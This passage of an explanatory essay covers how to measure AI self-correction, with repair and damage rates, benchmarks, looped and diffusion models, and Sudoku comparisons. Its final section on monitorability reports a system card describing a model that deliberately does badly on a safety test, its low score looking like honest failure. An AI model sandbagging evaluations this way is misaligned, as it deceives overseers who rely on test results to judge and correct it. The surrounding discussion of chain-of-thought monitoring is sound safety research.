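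Introspection researchers study the broader question of whether models can report on their own hidden states. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a "thought" into a model's network, and the model could sometimes detect and describe it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The four models they tested often reported that somebody had tampered with their hidden state here too. The models seemed to notice that something was unusual without being able to identify the cause.

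A model could catch many planted errors just by noticing something unusual. This would help much less with natural errors, which a model often makes because the wrong step looks likely to it. However, self-correction doesn't require introspection in the strict sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) doesn't count anything a model could infer by reading its own output as introspection, but a model that rereads its work and fixes a mistake has still corrected itself.

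### What makes a signal informative

The more successful signals come from training on the model's own mistakes. The Energy-Based Reasoner is trained on the states its own descent reaches, right or wrong, and HRM's halting score is trained on HRM's own answers. Johansson's energy was trained mostly on states distorted with random noise, which may look nothing like the states where the model goes wrong. Johansson suggests using states altered just enough to change the answer.

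Tying the signal directly to correctness also helps. HRM's training rewards right answers but doesn't penalise settling on wrong ones. The Energy-Based Reasoner's convergence loss does penalise this. Removing that loss cut accuracy by more than half, though part of the drop may have come from the model then memorising its training puzzles.

Even a well-trained signal may work only on problems like those in training. Ren and Liu gave HRM Sudokus with only one row or one cell blank. These are trivial for a person, but HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles. It often found the solution within a segment or two and then changed it to a wrong one, keeping its answer stable only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles with one blank cell, it never reached the right answer. On these easy puzzles, a changing state did not indicate that the answer needed more work.

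The remedy was to add an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some blanks filled in. HRM then kept its right answers on the simple puzzles, and its accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. A habit of rechecking may carry over between subjects more easily than a numerical estimate of correctness. More than 98% of the examples Tsui used to reduce the blind spot had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model corrected more mathematical errors afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested their stopping and selection rules on the same kinds of puzzle the model had trained on, so it is unknown whether those rules would work on unfamiliar ones.

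## How to measure whether a model corrected an error

A system that detects its errors still has to correct them without making right answers wrong. Final accuracy can't show whether the system does this, because it combines both kinds of change in one number. If revision raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 63% on 1,000 problems, the model may have corrected 30 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, or it may have corrected all 400 wrong answers and made 370 of the 600 right ones wrong.

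### Repair rate and damage rate

An answer can be right or wrong before revision and right or wrong afterwards, so there are four possible outcomes. These counts would also take accuracy from 60% to 63%:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Wrong before revision | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The damage rate is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, here 50 out of 600, or 8.3%. If $A$ is the accuracy before revision, $R$ the repair rate and $D$ the damage rate, revision changes accuracy by

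$$(1-A)\,R - A\,D.$$

In the example this is $0.4 \times 0.2 - 0.6 \times 0.083$, or 0.03.

The more accurate a model is, the more the damage rate matters. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would fall to 84.5%. Gains and losses balance at an accuracy of $R/(R+D)$, which is about 71%. This is the long-run formula from the reply to LeCun, so repeated revision would level off near 71% if the rates held. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because the first round is likely to repair the easiest errors.

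In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often revision repaired wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones, for 29 freely downloadable language models on reading comprehension, school arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic and Llama 3.1 70B on reading both repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 percentage points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The 70B model spoiled only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89.3% and had far more right answers to spoil.

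Models can behave very differently during revision even when their scores hardly change. OLMo 3 7B solved 533 arithmetic problems both before and after revision because the procedure kept its first answer in all but 18 cases. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 solved problems to 1,216, but it corrected 27 wrong answers and replaced 31 correct answers with wrong ones.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same answers to reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful instructions to switch answers increased the rate at which models made correct answers wrong more than the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. Both rates therefore depend on the task and instruction as well as the model.

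### Comparing revision with a restart

Suppose that in the worked example a fresh attempt solves 25% of the problems the model first got wrong. Restarting would then repair 100 of the 400 wrong answers, more than the 80 that revision repaired. But a fresh attempt is no more accurate on average than the first one. If it solves 60% of all the problems, it must fail on 100 of the 600 that the first attempt solved.

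| What the system does | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every first answer | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Revises every answer | 80 | 50 | 63 |
| Restarts on every problem | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Revises only wrong answers, using the answer key | 80 | 0 | 68 |
| Restarts only on wrong answers, using the answer key | 100 | 0 | 70 |

A program that restarted on a random 80% of the problems would repair 80 answers and spoil 80. Revision also repairs 80 but spoils only 50. Revision therefore shows some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but no special ability to fix the wrong ones.

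Huang and colleagues objected that using the answer key to choose which answers to revise inflates the scores. It can also favour the wrong method, because restarting beats revising with the key but does worse than revising without it.

### What counts as "before"

When somebody asks a model to revise a finished answer, correction can be measured by comparing the revision with that answer. Reasoning models mostly revise within a chain of thought, before they answer, so *First Try Matters* (2025) uses the first candidate answer in the chain as the baseline. Later reflection counts as corrective if it changes a wrong candidate to a right one, and as confirmatory if it leaves the candidate unchanged. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so the amount of reflection is a poor measure of correction.

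A text-diffusion or looped model may not write out any candidate answers. Researchers can decode its intermediate state at each step to get the answer it would produce if it stopped there. But an early wrong answer may be only a placeholder, like the digits in HRM's early Sudoku grids, in which case replacing it is ordinary progress rather than error correction.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, decoded the output of the text-diffusion model LLaDA 8B at each of 64 steps. The model had the right answer at some step on 80.5% of school arithmetic problems, but at the last step on only 68.5%. They conclude that later steps often overwrite right answers.

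Counting every right answer that later changed probably overstates the damage. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) points out that LLaDA never changes a token once it has accepted it. So if an answer changed, at least part of it was still blank at the earlier step, and the "right answer" at that step included a guess at the blank part. A model that makes several guesses will sometimes make the right one by chance. When Wang, Fang and colleagues took a weighted vote over all the steps, accuracy rose by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that many of these right answers didn't last long.

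A model such as LLaDA commits to an answer once it has accepted all the answer's tokens. DiffusionGemma and looped models have no such moment, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding when the model has settled on an answer. Cui and Ye (2026) provide one in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They ran Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, for 30 loops on each of 260 multiple-choice questions. They counted a change of answer only if the model preferred one option for at least three loops in a row, later preferred another for at least three, and finished with the second.

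Huginn changed its answer in this sense in 32% of cases, and 52% of those changes led to the right answer. The first choice was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, the model first classed starfish as fish and then switched to echinoderms. When Cui and Ye removed the right option, the model stayed undecided through all 30 loops, so looping alone doesn't make it settle on an answer.

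Their rule filters out brief guesses, but the three-loop minimum is arbitrary, and a careful study would also try two and five. Their figures also don't provide a damage rate. They sort the abandoned answers into the three wrong options, whose shares add up to 100%, so either Huginn never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown leaves those cases out.

Most looped language models seem to change their answers less often than Huginn. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded eight looped models after every loop and recorded when the model's top choice for each token stopped changing. In six models, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens had settled after the first loop, compared with 33% in Huginn.

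In those six models, most of the later change in the predicted probabilities came after the model's top token had stopped changing. The extra loops mainly raised that token's probability. So a change in the hidden state, or even in the probabilities, is not enough to count as a correction.

### Edits that correct nothing

Counting edits can overstate how often a model corrects errors. *Sumi* (2026) describes a text-diffusion model that, like DiffusionGemma, can replace any token. Its developers gave it up to seven extra passes over text it had already finished. Depending on the task, 58% to 100% of the extra passes changed at least one token, but at most one answer in 30 changed and accuracy stayed the same. The model mostly replaced tokens and then changed them back. The test used only 30 questions per task, so it could have missed a small benefit.

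*Reviser* (2026) describes small language models that write and edit text through cursor actions, including deletion. Between 93% and 97% of their outputs contained a deletion, and the models retyped the same token after 6% of deletions. GPT-2, an older language model, assigned the new token a higher probability than the deleted one in about 70% of cases. Even those edits aren't necessarily corrections, since a more probable token can still be wrong.

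### Controls

Revision uses extra computation, so a fair test gives the alternatives the same amount. This means counting every token a left-to-right model writes, or every pass through the layers of a diffusion or looped model. This matters because, with the same computation, many noisy runs improved the Tiny Recursive Model far more than one very long run.

A system that restarts several times also needs a way to choose among its answers, usually a majority vote. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that a plain majority vote gave a model that reasons in hidden states little or no benefit, while weighting the votes by a learned score of the hidden reasoning produced large gains. A test of looped models should therefore include both kinds of vote, because a plain majority vote can be too weak a baseline.

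**Unfinished or unreadable answers.** A second attempt can raise the score by completing an answer instead of correcting it. In Zhang's test, Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of tokens on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at the arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B's starting score of 17.4% is also suspiciously low. Command R7B, a model of similar size, solved 88.0% of the same kind of problems when Silver and colleagues tested it without planted errors. Zhang marks an answer wrong if the scoring program can't find it, so many of Llama's 381 repairs may have fixed the answer's format rather than the arithmetic. Researchers can check this by counting missing and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

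**Natural and inserted errors.** Natural errors show how a model behaves in use, while inserted errors let the researcher know exactly what is wrong and where. Randomly inserted errors are often too easy to spot. Silver and colleagues suggest inserting wrong continuations that the model considers likely, which would be closer to its natural errors.

A looped model has no written step to insert an error into, so the closest test is to disturb its hidden state. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state at the start of the loop. Ouro, which reads the prompt only once, produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. Huginn and two other models, which reread the prompt in every loop, were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. But these three models normally start from random numbers, so the noise amounts to a restart, and withstanding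 it doesn't show that they can detect an error.

**No answer key in the stopping rule.** Trying several numbers of loops and reporting the best result uses the answer key to decide when the model stops, though less obviously than using the key to stop it directly. In *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran LoopVL, a looped model that answers questions about images, for more loops than usual. Its accuracy on questions about charts was 76.3% with the usual number of loops, 56.8% with one and a half times as many and 14.7% with twice as many. The longest run must therefore have spoiled at least 80% of the answers that were right with the usual number. The best number of loops also differed between tasks, so choosing it on the test questions themselves would give too favourable a result.

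Liu and colleagues added small components that limit and redirect each update of the hidden state. With these components, accuracy on the chart questions fell only from 74.4% at the usual depth to 72.6% at twice that depth. Accuracy never exceeded the original 76.3%, so the method appears to have prevented new errors without correcting existing ones.

Researchers can legitimately use an answer key to analyze a model's corrections. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, used one to find loops that at first made the right answer more probable but then moved too far and made it less probable. In 72% to 83% of the cases they selected, taking only a quarter of the step raised the answer's probability above its level before the loop. This helps explain how loops do damage, but a model in use couldn't select those cases this way because it has no answer key. *Think-at-Hard*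 (2025) used an oracle to give a second loop only to tokens that a reference model had got wrong on its first pass, which avoided spoiling tokens that were already right. The result shows how much a good stopping rule might gain, but not what the model achieves without the oracle.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives it information from the answer key. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini received only its own wrong solutions and was told they were wrong. It corrected 16.9% of them, and 20.3% when the researchers also used the answer key to mark the errors. Neither figure measures intrinsic self-correction, and a test with only wrong answers can't show whether the model would change correct answers to wrong ones.

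A test needs enough problems to distinguish a real net gain from chance. The uncertainty in the gain depends on how many answers changed. In the worked example, with 80 repairs and 50 spoiled answers, the standard error is about $\sqrt{80 + 50}$, or 11 problems out of 1,000, so a gain of 30 is probably real. With 100 problems and the same rates, the model would repair 8 answers and spoil 5. The gain would still be three percentage points, but the standard error would be 3.6 points, so the result would be consistent with no gain.

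### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. Most methods raised accuracy, especially on hard questions, but reasoning models gained little. On school arithmetic, chain-of-thought prompting scored 92.0%, compared with 92.2% for the best correction method.

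CorrectBench reports its largest gains on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests that many first answers were missing or unreadable. CorrectBench reports only the change in accuracy, so its main results don't show how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

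Zhang's tests compare a trained gate, which examines the first answer and decides whether to revise it, with always keeping the first answer and always revising it. For Qwen 2.5 7B on reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3 Coder 30B on causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it unchanged. A gate could beat the first answer and still do worse than always revising, so both comparisons are necessary. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether the gates were tested on fresh problems.

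Tsui's Self-Correction Bench compares how often a model corrects an error in its own text with how often it corrects the same error in a user's. The blind spot is the percentage by which the first rate falls below the second. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the few commercial models on which the test could be run. Because the blind spot is a relative measure, it gives little information about how many errors a model corrects. A model that corrects 10% of its own errors and 20% of a user's has the same 50% blind spot as one that corrects 45% and 90%.

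For text-diffusion models, *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* introduced the Code Revision Benchmark. It takes working programs, replaces one to five tokens with others of the same kind, and keeps only the programs that then fail their tests. The model has to locate the errors and repair them in place. With one error, the token to which Dream 7B assigned the lowest confidence was the wrong one only 9% of the time. But Dream repaired 77.6% of the programs in one round of remasking, since it could remask several low-confidence tokens at once. After four rounds, 73.2% worked, so the later rounds must have broken some programs that the first had repaired.

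The benchmark also has a version whose errors are tokens that a model considered likely. Training on visible errors still helped models find the wrong token in this version, but the advantage it gave them in ranking that token as the most doubtful fell by about half.

| Test | Errors | Can it show damage? | Does it suit models that don't write their reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench | Natural | Only as part of the net change | Yes, if the model can take its earlier answer as input |
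| Zhang's tests | Natural | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Self-Correction Bench | Mostly inserted | No, every example contains an error | Poorly, since it needs written text to alter |
| Code Revision Benchmark | Inserted | Only to programs repaired in an earlier round | Yes for text diffusion, no for hidden-state reasoning |
| Cui and Ye's test | Natural | Yes, if researchers count abandoned right answers | Yes, if every intermediate state can be decoded |

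CorrectBench and Zhang's tests examine only a model's finished answers. They can show whether a second run improves an answer, but they miss any correction within a single run, where looped and diffusion models are supposed to have their advantage. Cui and Ye's approach is the best fit for looped models. It would also work on Sudoku-Extreme, where each puzzle has a single solution. Researchers could apply it to separate cells as well as whole grids, because scoring only whole grids would give no credit to a model that corrects 10 wrong cells but leaves one wrong.

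### A short test protocol

1. Choose the instruction, the computation limit and the rule for a committed answer in advance, using separate problems. For models that can be decoded at every step, a reasonable starting rule is the same answer for three steps in a row.
2. Run the model on at least 1,000 problems without inserting errors, and let it stop by its own rule. Use the answer key only for scoring.
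3. Save the answer at every step. Compare the first committed answer with the final one, and count the four outcomes. Put problems with no committed, finished or readable first answer in a separate group.
4. Run restarts on the same problems with the same total computation. Report their repair and damage rates, and the accuracy of a majority vote and of the model's own choice among the runs.
5. In a separate test, insert errors that the model considers likely. Include unaltered right answers as well, to see how often it changes something that was not wrong.
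6. Report the counts as well as the percentages, with the uncertainty in the net gain. Repeat the analysis with a shorter and a longer minimum for commitment.

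## Do the gains on puzzles carry over to other tasks?

Most of the evidence that looped and energy-based models correct themselves comes from Sudokus and mazes. Puzzles make good tests because a program can score every answer, but few people need an AI system to solve them. Logical Intelligence argues that the results matter elsewhere because chip design, energy grids and industrial control also require solutions whose parts are all consistent. The company reasons that an architecture that can't handle Sudoku won't handle those tasks. Even if that is right, solving Sudoku doesn't show that an architecture can handle them.

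### The Kona contest

In early 2026, Logical Intelligence opened a public web page on which its energy-based model, Kona 1.0, competed against language models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Visitors could enter their own Sudoku or load a random hard one.

After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2% of the puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. The language models together had solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, 6.9%. They took up to 90 seconds before giving a wrong answer or running out of time. Kona's computing time for the nearly 13,000 puzzles it solved cost about $4, while the language models cost around $11,000.

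The contest shows that a system built for Sudoku can be far faster and cheaper than a general language model that reasons in words. It is weak evidence about architecture, because the systems also differed in training. Kona had learned Sudoku, though without solved puzzles according to Logical Intelligence, while the language models had no special training. The company says that training them on Sudoku would have tested memory, not reasoning, but a model can learn a method from examples and apply it to new puzzles, as the small looped models do. A fairer test would be to train a left-to-right model and an energy-based model on the same puzzles.

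The company also stopped the language models from running code. Otherwise, they could have written a short program that tries digits and backtracks, and the contest would have tested their programming instead. The rule makes sense for studying reasoning, but it makes the contest a poor guide to which system a customer should use.

Kona scored 96.2% on puzzles from visitors and a random loader, so its result isn't comparable with scores on a fixed test. The Energy-Based Reasoner's 99.9% on Sudoku-Extreme is better evidence that the approach works on Sudoku.

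### Newer language models on Sudoku

Logical Intelligence described the language models' failure as "an inherent structural limitation" that neither more computation nor more Sudokus could remove. Later results contradict this. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) gave Sudoku-Extreme puzzles to language models that had no special training. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each attempted 200 puzzles and solved none. The models tested in October solved about half.

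The researchers also tested them on Maze-Hard and on snowflake Sudoku, an easier puzzle in which the digits 1 to 6 fill a pattern of joined hexagons. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each October model solved and the average length and cost of its attempts at Sudoku-Extreme.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard | Tokens per Sudoku | Cost per Sudoku (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
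| GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 100 | 26 | 28,336 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 100 | 26 | 50,794 | 1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 96 | 12 | 18,797 | 0.19 |

Each Sudoku score comes from only 50 puzzles, so it could easily be off by seven points, but the rise from zero is much too large to be chance. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) found a similar rise across 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Language models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles, OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0%, and scores climbed steeply from November 2025.

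These models solve puzzles by writing a great deal. Davis and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 tokens and an hour per puzzle. A model would have to write more than 300 tokens per second to complete GPT-6 Astra's average attempt in 90 seconds, so the newer models might also have done badly under the contest's conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 23 puzzles, running out of tokens on 14 of them. A higher token limit might have raised its score, though some of those attempts may have failed anyway.

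The claim about efficiency has therefore held up much better than the claim about what is possible. Kona cost about 0.03 cents per solved puzzle, and even GPT-6.1 Sol cost hundreds of times more per attempt.

On the mazes, the most common mistake was a path longer than the shortest one, and fixing that requires a better search. The second most common was a badly formed grid, nearly always with a row of 29 characters instead of 30. A model that could go back and insert the missing character might fix this if it detected the error.

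### DiffusionGemma before and after Sudoku training

DiffusionGemma is a cleaner comparison than the Kona contest because Google DeepMind tested the same model before and after training it on Sudokus. Accuracy rose from 0% to 84.4%. The training adjusted about 8 million of the model's 25.2 billion parameters without changing its design. When the company retrained all the parameters on roughly 16,000 examples, accuracy was just over 85%.

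The jump weakens arguments based on architecture alone, including Logical Intelligence's, because the model could already rewrite any token before the training. Some of the initial failure may have been due to format. In the one example that Google DeepMind prints, the prompt asked for only the solved grid, but the untrained model built a faulty grid in its chain of thought and never gave an answer.

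It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better correction. DiffusionGemma used an average of 40.7 refinement steps on a canvas before the training and 10.7 afterwards, out of a possible 48. It could need fewer steps because it makes better first guesses or because it repairs its mistakes more efficiently. Counting how many cells changed from a settled wrong digit to the right one would help separate these explanations.

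The same kind of training helped much less on a task in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also trained DiffusionGemma on PubMedQA, in which a model reads a medical abstract, answers yes, no or maybe, and explains why. Accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, although the explanations became much closer in wording to the reference explanations. The number of steps went up this time, from 18 to 32. The model could already do this task fairly well, so it had less to gain.

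To test whether a left-to-right model would learn Sudoku just as well, Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and had it write out the 81 digits without any intermediate steps. It solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. They also trained versions on easier puzzles, made by blanking random cells in a finished grid. Single attempts succeeded 98.6% of the time with one blank, 55.9% with 16 blanks and 8.7% with 32.

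Google DeepMind's example puzzle has about half its cells filled in, so it is closer to the 32-blank puzzles than to Sudoku-Extreme, where less than a third are filled. If that example is typical, DiffusionGemma did far better than the left-to-right model on puzzles with a similar number of blanks. But DiffusionGemma is also about 30 times larger than that model and was trained on about 16 times as many puzzles.

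The work of Davis and colleagues allows a more informative comparison. Their own solver, the Lattice Deduction Transformer, has only 800,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as the Qwen model. After training on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without altered copies, it solved 96.5% of the test puzzles. Architecture evidently matters a lot when a model has to produce a grid without writing out its working, but the October results show that it matters less when a language model can write tens of thousands of tokens first.

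### Puzzle solvers on unfamiliar problems

The Lattice Deduction Transformer is a useful test of how far puzzle skills carry over because it detects Sudoku errors almost perfectly. For each cell, it keeps a list of the digits still possible. At every step, a looped network crosses out digits it predicts are impossible. If that doesn't settle the puzzle, the program picks an unsettled cell and guesses its digit. A separate output estimates whether the grid has become contradictory, and if so, the program discards the attempt and restarts from the original puzzle.

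The solver can also run out of time and give no answer. With altered copies of the training puzzles, it solved more than 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme and gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million tries.

This reliability depended on the test puzzles resembling the training puzzles. Davis and colleagues trained the solver on snowflake Sudokus with four to six hexagons and tested it on larger ones. It solved 99.3% of puzzles with seven hexagons and got 0.7% wrong. At ten hexagons, it solved 50.0% and got 30.9% wrong, so it often accepted a faulty grid as finished. A version trained on six to eight hexagons solved 99.4% of puzzles with nine and ten, so a modest increase in size need not be a problem.

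The solver had a different weakness on mazes. The test mazes were the same size as the training mazes, and it solved at least 99% of them. But 33 of its 36 failures were wrong answers, almost all of them paths slightly longer than the shortest one. This mistake can't be seen by looking at any small part of the grid, unlike a clash between two digits.

The method did worst on ARC-AGI, where the solver must infer each puzzle's rule before it can detect that a guess breaks it. A simple adaptation reached about 36%, and extra searching didn't help. Davis and colleagues explain that the contradiction signal became unreliable, so the search couldn't separate good guesses from bad ones.

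Language models do worse than small looped models on Sudoku but can do better on ARC. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and other large reasoning models at 0% on Sudoku-Extreme. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, well ahead of every small looped model in the comparison. The ARC scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the gap is approximate.

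Changing the size of an ordinary Sudoku has a similar effect. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), the looped models HRM and TRM trained on nine-by-nine grids and then solved none of the four-by-four grids. The language model GPT-OSS-20B solved all of the four-by-four grids, though it couldn't reliably solve nine-by-nine ones. HRM and TRM can't accept larger grids without more training, because they have no way to represent symbols beyond 9.

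Methods developed for ordinary text can also fail on puzzles. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search in Generation Order* (2026) presents a method that lets text-diffusion models explore several orders for filling in tokens. The paper treats four-by-four Sudoku as an outlier and excludes it from its general conclusions about reasoning. Its explanation is that a token's probability may be a poor indicator of whether the grid obeys the rules, which would leave a search based on those probabilities with little useful guidance.

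### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma does worse than Gemma 4, the left-to-right model it came from, on mathematics, science and programming, which are closer than puzzles to the work people give language models. Google DeepMind also ran DiffusionGemma's final weights from left to right, which its shared design allows. The table gives scores with a chain of thought, and its last two rows are averages over seven tests.

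| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma's weights, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per response | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

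DiffusionGemma generates text about five times as fast as Gemma 4, even when Gemma 4 uses a drafting program that proposes several tokens at a time. DiffusionGemma's responses are also shorter. At the models' average speeds, a response takes about 3 seconds from DiffusionGemma and 24 from Gemma 4. This speed advantage applies when a computer handles few requests at once, and it disappears at roughly 32.

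Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the lower scores:

- The company converted a left-to-right model instead of training a diffusion model from the beginning.
- The first stage of the conversion was fairly short because of limited computing power. Scores with a chain of thought were still rising as it went on.
- The second stage aimed for speed as well as quality, at some cost to the best scores the model could reach.
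- DiffusionGemma inherited design choices and a mix of training data that suited Gemma 4 and may not suit diffusion.
- The final model reasons briefly, so it misses some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

These reasons are plausible, and results from another model support the idea that diffusion itself isn't the obstacle. Mercury 2, a commercial text-diffusion model, scored 91.7% on AIME 2026 in the same comparison, higher than Gemma 4, though it scored only 75.2% on GPQA Diamond. Its maker hasn't disclosed its size, so it may be a larger model.

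On AIME, DiffusionGemma trails Gemma 4 by 19.2 points, and running its weights from left to right (the table's middle column) recovers 15.1 of them. It recovers 6.6 of the 9.1 points lost on GPQA Diamond, but only 2.3 of the 8.0 lost on LiveCodeBench. So on the first two tests, the model did much better when it could not rewrite its earlier tokens.

Switching to left-to-right writing removes rewriting, but it also stops the model from choosing many tokens at once and lengthens the responses by about 30%, so the comparison doesn't show that rewriting does harm. DiffusionGemma produces nearly 20 tokens per pass through the network, and tokens chosen together can clash. Rewriting may repair many of those clashes and still leave the model less accurate than one that never creates them. To isolate self-correction, researchers could run DiffusionGemma twice with the same number of steps, once as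 it is and once with every token frozen as soon as the sampler keeps it. The difference in accuracy would come from rewriting.

### Video models that change a wrong choice

Diffusion models for video can revise any part of their output until the last step, and some can solve visual problems. For example, a user might supply a picture of a maze and ask for a video of the route being drawn. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that such a model mostly works out the route in all the frames together, over successive refinement steps, rather than frame by frame, the way a left-to-right model works token by token.

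To see what the model was doing partway through, they decoded its current guess at the finished video. If $x_0$ is the finished video and $x_1$ is pure noise, the mixture at noise level $s$ is

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1.$$

The network predicts $v = x_1 - x_0$, so subtracting $s\,v$ from the mixture gives an estimate of $x_0$. The researchers could turn this estimate into an ordinary picture at every step.

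In one example, a ball had to bounce and hit a target. The model's early guesses contained four possible end points, but its later guesses contained only the correct one. In another, the model had to rotate a shape made of cubes. It started with the wrong number of cubes in the wrong arrangement and fixed both within several steps. When it had to circle a diamond, it first marked two shapes and then dropped the wrong one.

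Wang, Cai and colleagues call such changes self-correction, but they present selected examples and no repair or damage rate. They inspected 200 examples by hand and found that 72% showed several possible answers at once during the early steps. That figure measures exploration, which doesn't necessarily involve correcting an error. A model that shows two diamonds and then keeps one may never have settled on the wrong diamond. The rotated cubes look more like a correction, but that wrong answer appeared at the first step and may have been only a placeholder.

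One of the videos shows a robot that seems to take both routes through a maze until one of them fades. The model drops that route without anything happening in the world. A physical robot can also revise its plan before it moves, but after a wrong turn it has to detect the mistake through its sensors and act again. Success at revising a plan therefore doesn't guarantee success at correcting mistakes with outside feedback.

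The researchers also tested how well the model recovers from damage. On a benchmark of video reasoning tasks scored from 0 to 1, their main model normally scored 0.685. Replacing every frame with random noise at a single step cut this to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less harm, because the model could restore that frame from its neighbours. The researchers take this as evidence that the reasoning happens across steps rather than across frames. The comparison is uneven, since the first kind of damage destroys every frame and the second leaves most of them intact. But the results suggest that the model repairs local damage well and has trouble starting again when few steps remain.

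Training made a large difference here, as it did for DiffusionGemma. The main model is a version of Wan2.2, a freely available video generator, with extra training on reasoning tasks. Without that training, Wan2.2 scored 0.371, although it refines its videos in the same way. On kinds of task that the extra training had not covered, the score rose from 0.329 to 0.610, so a large part of what the model learned carried over. People scored 0.974 on the whole benchmark.

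Wang, Cai and colleagues raised the score further, from 0.685 to 0.716, by running the model from three different sets of random noise and averaging some of its hidden states at the first step. With six runs the score fell to 0.675, perhaps because the runs favoured different solutions. Because the averaging happens before the model has settled on an answer, it probably steers the model towards a good answer early and does little to repair a bad one.

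A faster version of the model, which used 4 refinement steps instead of 50, gives a rough idea of how much the later steps contribute. It scored 0.605. Part of the loss may come from weaker reasoning training, because the researchers made this version by combining the reasoning training with a separate set of adjustments for speed, each at half strength. Even if the 46 missing steps caused the whole loss, they added only 0.08 on this benchmark, and correcting errors can have been only part of what they did.

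## Can people follow a correction that is not written down?

When a video model drops a wrong route through a maze, the finished video shows no trace of it. Wang, Cai and colleagues saw such changes only because they decoded the model's prediction at every step. Similarly, the final output doesn't show the tokens a text-diffusion model overwrote or the numbers a looped model replaced in its hidden state. But when a left-to-right model writes "wait" and tries again, both the mistake and the correction stay in its chain of thought, where a person or a monitoring program can read them.

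The missing record hardly matters for a Sudoku, because a program can check the grid, but it does matter when the result alone doesn't show whether the model behaved well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. The low score looks like an honest failure, but the model's reasoning might reveal the intention. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this access to a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety. They ask developers to consider how design choices affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or explain a model's behaviour from what the model shows.

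### Opaque serial depth

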